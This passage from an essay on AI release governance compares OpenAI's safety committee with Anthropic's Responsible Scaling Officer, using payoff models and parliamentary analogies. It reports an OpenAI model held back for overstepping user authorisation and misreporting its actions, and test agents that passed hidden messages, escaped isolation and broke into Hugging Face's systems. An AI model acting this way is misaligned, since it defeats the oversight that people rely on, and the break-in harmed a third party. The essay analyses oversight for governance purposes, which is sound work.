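In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever held up a release. He answered the question in May 2026, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit origins. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" and had delayed other releases by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. The quoted passages don't identify the models or explain the committee's concerns.

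The requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. The committee can hold up a release, and so keep a model from earning money, until the company answers its questions. An adviser without that power could only ask. Such a delay is also easy to reverse, so the committee needs less evidence to justify it than to cancel a model.

In an early criticism of the agreements, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony now provides some evidence, but it is thin. The absence of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for things the company was willing to give. Kolter also spoke of "requesting" delays, though the California agreement lets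 the committee require them, a difference that would show only if the company refused a request.

### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Horne (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

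Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as Astra. If so, the committee at least chose not to stop this one, for reasons that are not public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long safety report published the same day, includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Outside tests like these give a committee evidence beyond the company's own claims.

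The company's written rules gave the committee less help. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework specified no safeguards for a model at the critical level, though OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain complained that the company classed Astra as critical before updating the framework, and so had to improvise its safeguards. In August OpenAI had announced new safeguards and an update to the framework, and had slowed some of its training in the meantime.

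The missing rules made the committee's task harder. A committee can check a model against safeguards the company has fixed in advance, but without them it has to decide what would be enough while the company is waiting to launch, much as Thiokol's engineers had to defend a temperature limit on the night before a flight. The committee could have avoided some of this difficulty, since the 2024 reforms gave it the job of approving the framework.

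### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns its own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

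The Associated Press attributed the decision to OpenAI and did not mention the committee. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called the decision "seemingly unilateral". On the public evidence, the company stopped this release itself after a warning from its own safety staff.

The committee could still have influenced the decision. Managers who expect a refusal may drop a proposal before the committee sees it, just as Congress avoids sending the president bills he would veto. But managers would also drop a proposal if they were worried about the model, or about their reputation after a summer of safety incidents, and one case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

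When the company recommends against a release, the committee has little reason to doubt the advice, because the company is biased toward releasing. The committee needs its own information mainly when the company recommends going ahead. The decision on GPT-6 Astra was therefore a harder test of the committee than the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, and the public knows less about it.

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for holding back the model but objected that a private company should not make that decision. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, likewise welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* and asked for independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. The committee partly answers this objection because its members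 don't work for the company, though most of them also sit on its board.

### Changes of membership in 2026

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the boards of both OpenAI's nonprofit and the company in July 2026. Not For Private Gain noted that their banks are OpenAI customers, and that Kolter was then the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. D'Angelo, a member of the committee, also runs a business that is a major customer. Such ties may make it harder for a member to refuse a release, as Thiokol may have found it harder to refuse NASA.

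On 9 September Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. At OpenAI he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. He left in 2021 and founded a research centre that studies whether AI models could threaten the people who build them. The California agreement required the nonprofit to have, by late October 2026, a second director who serves only on its board. Christiano meets that condition as long as he stays off the company's board.

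Christiano's views differ sharply from those of a typical company director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but cautioned that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also said that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they could verify.

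A member with these beliefs will want to halt more releases than one who thinks the danger is remote. He would be overcautious only if his estimates were too high. If they are about right, the public should want a strict committee too. He brings technical knowledge that most company directors lack, which should help the committee interpret test results and ask for better tests, but he still has to rely on the company to run most of them.

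### What reaches the committee

By law, the committee's chair sees what the company's directors see, and the company must provide the nonprofit with the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But the committee needs time to use this access, and all its members serve part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help them oversee the company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharper critics, said in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

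Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court in *Musk v. Altman* that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation. Since the company employs the experts and the committee only has to check their conclusions, this division of labour is defensible if those conclusions reach the committee intact.

Suppose OpenAI's researchers find a serious flaw in one in five of the models the company wants to release. Releasing a sound model benefits society by 1, and releasing a flawed one harms it by 5. The committee has the same formal powers in each of the following cases, and it halts every model it knows is flawed. If it hears about every flaw, the average payoff per proposed model is 0.8. If managers relay only half of the warnings, a tenth of all proposed models are flawed ones that the committee clears, and the payoff falls to 0.8 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.3. If they relay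 only one warning in five, the payoff is zero, the same as if the company never released anything.

A committee that knew it was hearing less than a fifth of the warnings would refuse every model until it got better information. This gives managers a reason to keep it informed. But the committee can't count the warnings it never receives, so it may go on trusting briefings that leave too much out.

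Some testimony suggests that this worry is realistic at OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, formerly the company's chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. That board, which reviewed models inside the company, was separate from the Safety and Security Committee. The testimony comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but it concerns the kind of information an overseer depends on.

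In summer 2026, during tests of unreleased OpenAI models, AI agents escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, whose account draws on OpenAI's own reports, there were warnings beforehand. In May a team noticed agents exchanging messages that should have been impossible. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about any of this before the break-in. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

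The committee also depends on staff to raise concerns, and fewer warnings would reach it if researchers came to think that speaking up was risky. It could guard against this by hearing from researchers directly, without their managers present. OpenAI took a first step in its 2024 reforms, when it promised the committee regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams.

### What happens after a halt

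After a halt, the company can still test the model, use it for its own research and return with a revised version. A halt therefore sets the company back less, which makes it easier for the committee to be strict. But because the company can keep using the model, the default of no release is not always safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so before any customer had the models, so halting their release would not have prevented the break-in.

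The committee's power may extend beyond releases. The California agreement covers the safety of "model development and deployment", and a broad approval right could apply to a decision to resume a dangerous test. But the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. If the committee could not stop training or internal use, the company would choose most of the default, which is what happens after a veto. In Mylovanov's model, the principal keeps control by choosing the default herself.

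In September 2026, a week before it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, which is a stricter default than halting a release. It said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company made this decision itself, and it also judges when the condition is met. A committee with the power to approve the restart would make the pause a real constraint.

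### Staged release as a range of options

OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow over the next week.

In Kartik and colleagues' account of Congress and the president, a proposer that is unsure what the veto holder will accept does better to offer a range of options than a single take-it-or-leave-it bill. A restricted release fits this reasoning. If the company proposed only a full release and misjudged the committee, it might not get to release the model at all. If it also offered a version for vetted customers, a worried committee could approve that instead. OpenAI may have had other reasons for releasing the model in stages, such as seeing how people misused it before giving more of them access. A company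 that cared only about safety could well have chosen the same plan.

The committee's power to require safeguards gives it a range of options even if the company doesn't offer one. The rule on lesser-included offences serves the same purpose in criminal trials. Without this power, a company that expected a friendly committee could propose only a full release and rely on the committee to prefer that to no release.

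Staging a release also changes what happens if the committee refuses. Suppose the committee thinks that 0.3 is the prudent level on the earlier scale. If the alternative is no release, it will accept anything up to 0.6. But if the model is already out at 0.2, refusing the next stage leaves it at 0.2, and the committee will accept no more than 0.4. A small first stage therefore lets the committee hold later stages to a lower level. A company sure of the committee's view would rather ask for 0.6 at the start, so a company has a reason to stage the release only if it is unsure of that view or wants to learn from the first customers.

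The stages help the committee only if it can decide on each one separately. If it approves the whole schedule at the start, later customers get the model even if the first ones discover problems, unless the committee stops the rollout. A week also leaves little time for problems to appear, let alone for part-time directors to hear of them and meet. The published terms of the two state agreements don't specify whether a wider stage counts as a new release.

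## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer: halting compared with sign-off

OpenAI's committee of part-time directors can stop a release. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a release. The officer is responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The company is the proposer and the officer is a veto holder. The principal is again the public, since Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

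### What the officer may do

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives the officer the duty of "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions", which is sign-off in form. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it and receives reports of violations.

The officer shares the largest decisions with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify those dangers. The chief executive and the officer together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it.

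The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. If both must agree, the officer can block a plan, as the risk manager at Berg's bank could block a loan. If the chief executive's view prevails, the officer is only an adviser. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urged investors to ask how the company would resolve such disputes, and whether its safeguards would survive the financial pressure of a delay.

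It is also unclear which decisions count as "relevant". Anthropic doesn't write a Risk Report for each release. A model released between reports needs its own published risk analysis only if it is significantly more capable than the models the company has already analysed. For other releases, the officer's power depends on what "relevant" means, which is for the officer to interpret.

### What the board and the Trust learn

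Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions. It wanted them to make sure that its leaders had reasons to take extreme risks seriously.

Once the chief executive and the officer have approved a Risk Report, they must promptly send it, their decisions and the staff feedback to the board and the Trust, but neither body has to agree. The versions of the policy in force from October 2024 to February 2026 required the chief executive and the officer to share a decision to go ahead before acting on it, which gave the board and the Trust a chance to object.

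The one exception is when a decision to go ahead depends in large part on the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. Both the board and the Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report. This extra check makes sense because a company in a race can nearly always find a rival whose conduct seems to justify its own.

In April 2026 the Trust gained some control over the information it receives. It can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and the company has to brief it regularly. Otherwise it influences releases through the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Trust could elect four of the seven directors in October, but one of its seats was vacant and Amodei, the chief executive, broke ties. If the Trust's three directors had opposed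 a release and the other three had supported it, he would have decided.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. The policy lets the Trust block a release only when the company relies on the argument about other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

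### The officer's record so far

Two of Anthropic's co-founders have held the post. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer. Both men helped run the work that the officer has to judge. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of NASA's rule against grading one's own work, but it lets staff report a breach to someone other than the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board director.

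There is no public record of an officer refusing to approve a release. The publicly known lapses are mild. Anthropic (2026) reviewed the policy's first year and listed four, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests in which the testers did not try hard enough to draw out what a model could do. The company judged that none had made its models appreciably more dangerous. It then doubled the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

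The role changed most in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the 2023 policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. An officer could therefore refuse a release by pointing to a missing safeguard. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise, on the grounds that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delay only in some situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors or when they all have strong safeguards. In other cases the officer must judge whether an argument for going ahead is good enough, and a refusal based on judgement alone is harder to defend.

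The company can pause at any time, and it did so in November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Amodei had announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models. He also delayed the first stage of training for the next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing these steps, Amodei called them voluntary and hoped to formalise them over time. The officer's role in these decisions is not public, but if the officer's approval is necessary, Amodei can't end the pause on releases alone.

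### When the officer says nothing

A safety officer might only advise the chief executive, or might have the right to halt a release or to sign off on it. If the only question is whether a release goes ahead, and the officer always decides it, the two rights give the officer the same control.

| | Advice | Halting right | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer objects | The chief executive decides | The release stops | The release stops |
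| The officer says nothing | The release goes ahead | The release goes ahead | The release waits |
| The evidence is unclear | The chief executive decides | The release usually goes ahead | The release usually waits |
| A released model does harm | People blame the chief executive | People blame the company, and perhaps the officer for not acting | People blame the officer who signed |

An officer may say nothing because they are ill or overworked, or because nobody told them about the release. Suppose a company proposes 100 releases. Ninety are sound and worth 1 each, and 10 have a flaw that would do harm of 5 each. The officer spots every flaw in the models they examine, but has time to examine only 80% of the models before their planned release dates.

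Under a halting right, two flawed models are released unexamined, and the total payoff is 90 − 2 × 5 = 80. Under sign-off, no flawed model is released, but 18 sound ones are delayed. If delay reduces the value of a sound release by a tenth, the total is 90 − 1.8 = 88.2. If the delayed models are never released, the total is 90 − 18 = 72.

| Arrangement | Total payoff if a flawed release does harm worth 5 | Total payoff if it does harm worth 50 |
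|---|---|---|
| Halting right | 80 | −10 |
| Sign-off, with late releases losing a tenth of their value | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Sign-off, with late releases never happening | 72 | 72 |

In this example, the officer's workload affects how much better one right is than the other, but not which one is better. That depends on whether releasing the unexamined models does more harm than the value lost by holding them back. If the harm from a flawed release is greater than 9, the average unexamined model does more harm than good, and sign-off is better even if every late release is lost.

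A halting right does better if the officer can also withdraw a model after release. If the officer withdraws it when only a fifth of the harm has happened, the total under a halting right rises from 80 to 88, almost the same as under sign-off with short delays. But a company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the parameters for anyone to download.

The two rights also give the company different incentives to support the officer. With a halting right, a company that wants to release its models benefits from the officer's backlog, because 92 of the 100 models go out instead of 90. With sign-off, only 72 go out on time, so the company has a reason to hire more staff for the officer.

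### Two procedures in Parliament

The British Parliament has both a right to halt and a right of sign-off over delegated legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers make under powers in an Act. Parliament can accept or reject these regulations but, with rare exceptions, cannot amend them. Under the negative procedure, regulations stay in force unless either the Commons or the Lords votes to annul them within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, they usually cannot take effect until both Houses have approved them. Most regulations follow the negative procedure, and Parliament usually reserves the affirmative one for more important matters.

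The negative procedure is a halting right, and it is hard to use. The government controls most of the Commons' time and does not have to arrange a vote before the 40 days run out. In December 2016 ministers raised the limit on university tuition fees in England. The Commons agreed to a motion to revoke the regulations in September 2017, but the deadline had long passed and the higher fees stayed. The Commons voted down an order on paraffin prices in October 1979 and did not annul any regulations in the four decades that followed.

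Under the affirmative procedure, the government needs approval before a measure can take effect. In October 2015 ministers asked the Lords to approve cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people on low incomes. Rather than reject the cuts, the Lords declined to consider them until the government had responded to an analysis of their effects and offered protection to the people who would lose money. The cuts could not take effect, and the government abandoned them a month later.

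Requiring approval does not guarantee close scrutiny. The Commons sends most affirmative regulations to a small committee for a debate of at most 90 minutes, and because the government normally has a majority, the Commons almost always approves them. Sign-off likewise prevents unapproved releases, but someone could still approve a release without reading the evidence.

In an emergency, a compromise is to let a decision take effect immediately but lapse unless it is later approved. England's first Covid-19 lockdown rules, which took effect in March 2020, would have lapsed if Parliament had not approved them within 28 days, not counting recesses.

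Anthropic's policy contains something like each procedure. The board and the Trust are told of an approved Risk Report and can object while the company carries on, though the policy sets no vote to annul and no deadline. If the company relies on the argument about other companies' models, the board and the Trust must approve, as under the affirmative procedure. For a new model used only internally, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Nothing lapses if the board and the Trust stay silent, so they have less power than Parliament had over the lockdown rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, a stage at which OpenAI's committee may have no say.

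Someone also has to decide which procedure applies. When Britain left the European Union, ministers could choose the negative procedure for many regulations adapting EU law. In 2018 Parliament set up committees to examine those choices and recommend the affirmative procedure where they thought it necessary, but ministers could refuse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer approve the report setting out the company's reasons, so they have a large say in whether the argument about other companies' models plays a "major role". An outside reviewer could check their judgement.

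### Who has to produce the evidence

Evidence about an AI model's dangers is often inconclusive, and that is when the burden of proof matters most, as it did on the night before the Challenger launch. An officer whose sign-off is required can wait for more tests when unsure, whereas one with a right to halt has to justify stopping the company, usually with data that the company holds.

Anthropic has moved the burden of proof over time. From October 2024 its policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of ability, so doubt counted as a reason for stronger safeguards. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against helping people make weapons of mass destruction, having neither established nor ruled out that the model needed them. Although it concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold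 for automating AI research, it conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Under version 3.4, a model has crossed the research threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has. The threshold covers AI that could replace all the company's research staff, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Such doubt would have been a reason to act under the earlier standard, but it has no automatic effect under the current one.

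Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Stricter rules apply to a model that crosses it. For instance, an outsider must review any Risk Report on such a model if the public version leaves out important information. The officer, who interprets the policy, has to decide whether a threshold met on the basis of expected progress applies to any existing model.

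Outside reviewers cannot settle the question in time for a release. They receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, within a week of when the board and the Trust receive it. They then have 30 days to comment. METR's review appeared 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the board's, which would at least help when the board has to approve.

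### Who takes the blame

An officer's fear of blame can make the right to halt and the right to sign off produce different decisions, even when the officer never misses a release. Suppose again that a sound release brings 1 unit of benefit and a flawed one does 5 units of harm. Society should want the release to go ahead if the chance of a flaw is below one in six.

Under sign-off, the officer's name is on every release that goes wrong, which gives the officer the same reason to be too cautious as an ethics board has. If this leads the officer to count the harm from a flawed release double, they will approve a release only if the chance of a flaw is below one in eleven, or 9%. Under a halting right, the officer's visible act is stopping a release, and colleagues will remember a sound model that the officer held up. If this leads the officer to count the lost value of a sound model double,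 they will halt a release only if the chance of a flaw is above two in seven, or 29%. So if the chance of a flaw is 20%, the same officer with the same evidence would withhold approval under sign-off but let the release proceed under a halting right.

Nobody has measured these effects in AI companies, and they could be the reverse. An officer whose salary and shares depend on the company may worry more about delay than about harm, whether the right is to halt or to sign off. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing, so a long delay would be expensive, and everyone at the company would know who had caused it. Sharma suggests that companies should calculate the effects of a 90-day delay before approving a launch, including the computing bills and what they owe to customers. An officer can refuse more easily if the company has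 already planned for the cost.

Companies can also reduce the blame for using a halting right by making its use routine, as the checklist did for the nurses at Johns Hopkins.

### Choosing between them

One argument for giving the officer only a halting right is that most releases are sound, and customers lose something whenever one waits for a busy officer. The officer can also concentrate on the few models that look dangerous instead of working through a queue of minor updates. And an officer who only objects doesn't have to vouch for a model's safety. Nobody can certify with present methods that an advanced model is safe, so if sign-off were required, an honest officer might never sign, and a less careful one might sign out of habit. A signature can also shield the company, as Thiokol's signed fax reassured officials before the Challenger launch.

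The argument for sign-off is that some releases could do so much harm that nobody should make them by accident. Sign-off also gives the company a reason to send the officer its test results early, since withholding them only delays the launch. With a halting right, the officer may learn of a danger after customers have the model. The objection about vouching is weaker if the signature means only that the officer has seen the evidence and thinks the risk is acceptable, which is close to what Anthropic's policy requires.

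A company can give its officer a halting right over some decisions and a sign-off right over others. The FDA has a halting right over the first human trials of a new drug, which can usually begin 30 days after the drugmaker applies unless the agency objects. But the drugmaker can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. An AI company could let small updates and limited tests proceed unless the officer objected within a fixed time, and require the officer's approval for a model that is much more capable than its predecessors or that the company could not withdraw.

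Governments could also hold a veto. US Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. A release would then need approval from both the officer and a government official whom the company could not replace.
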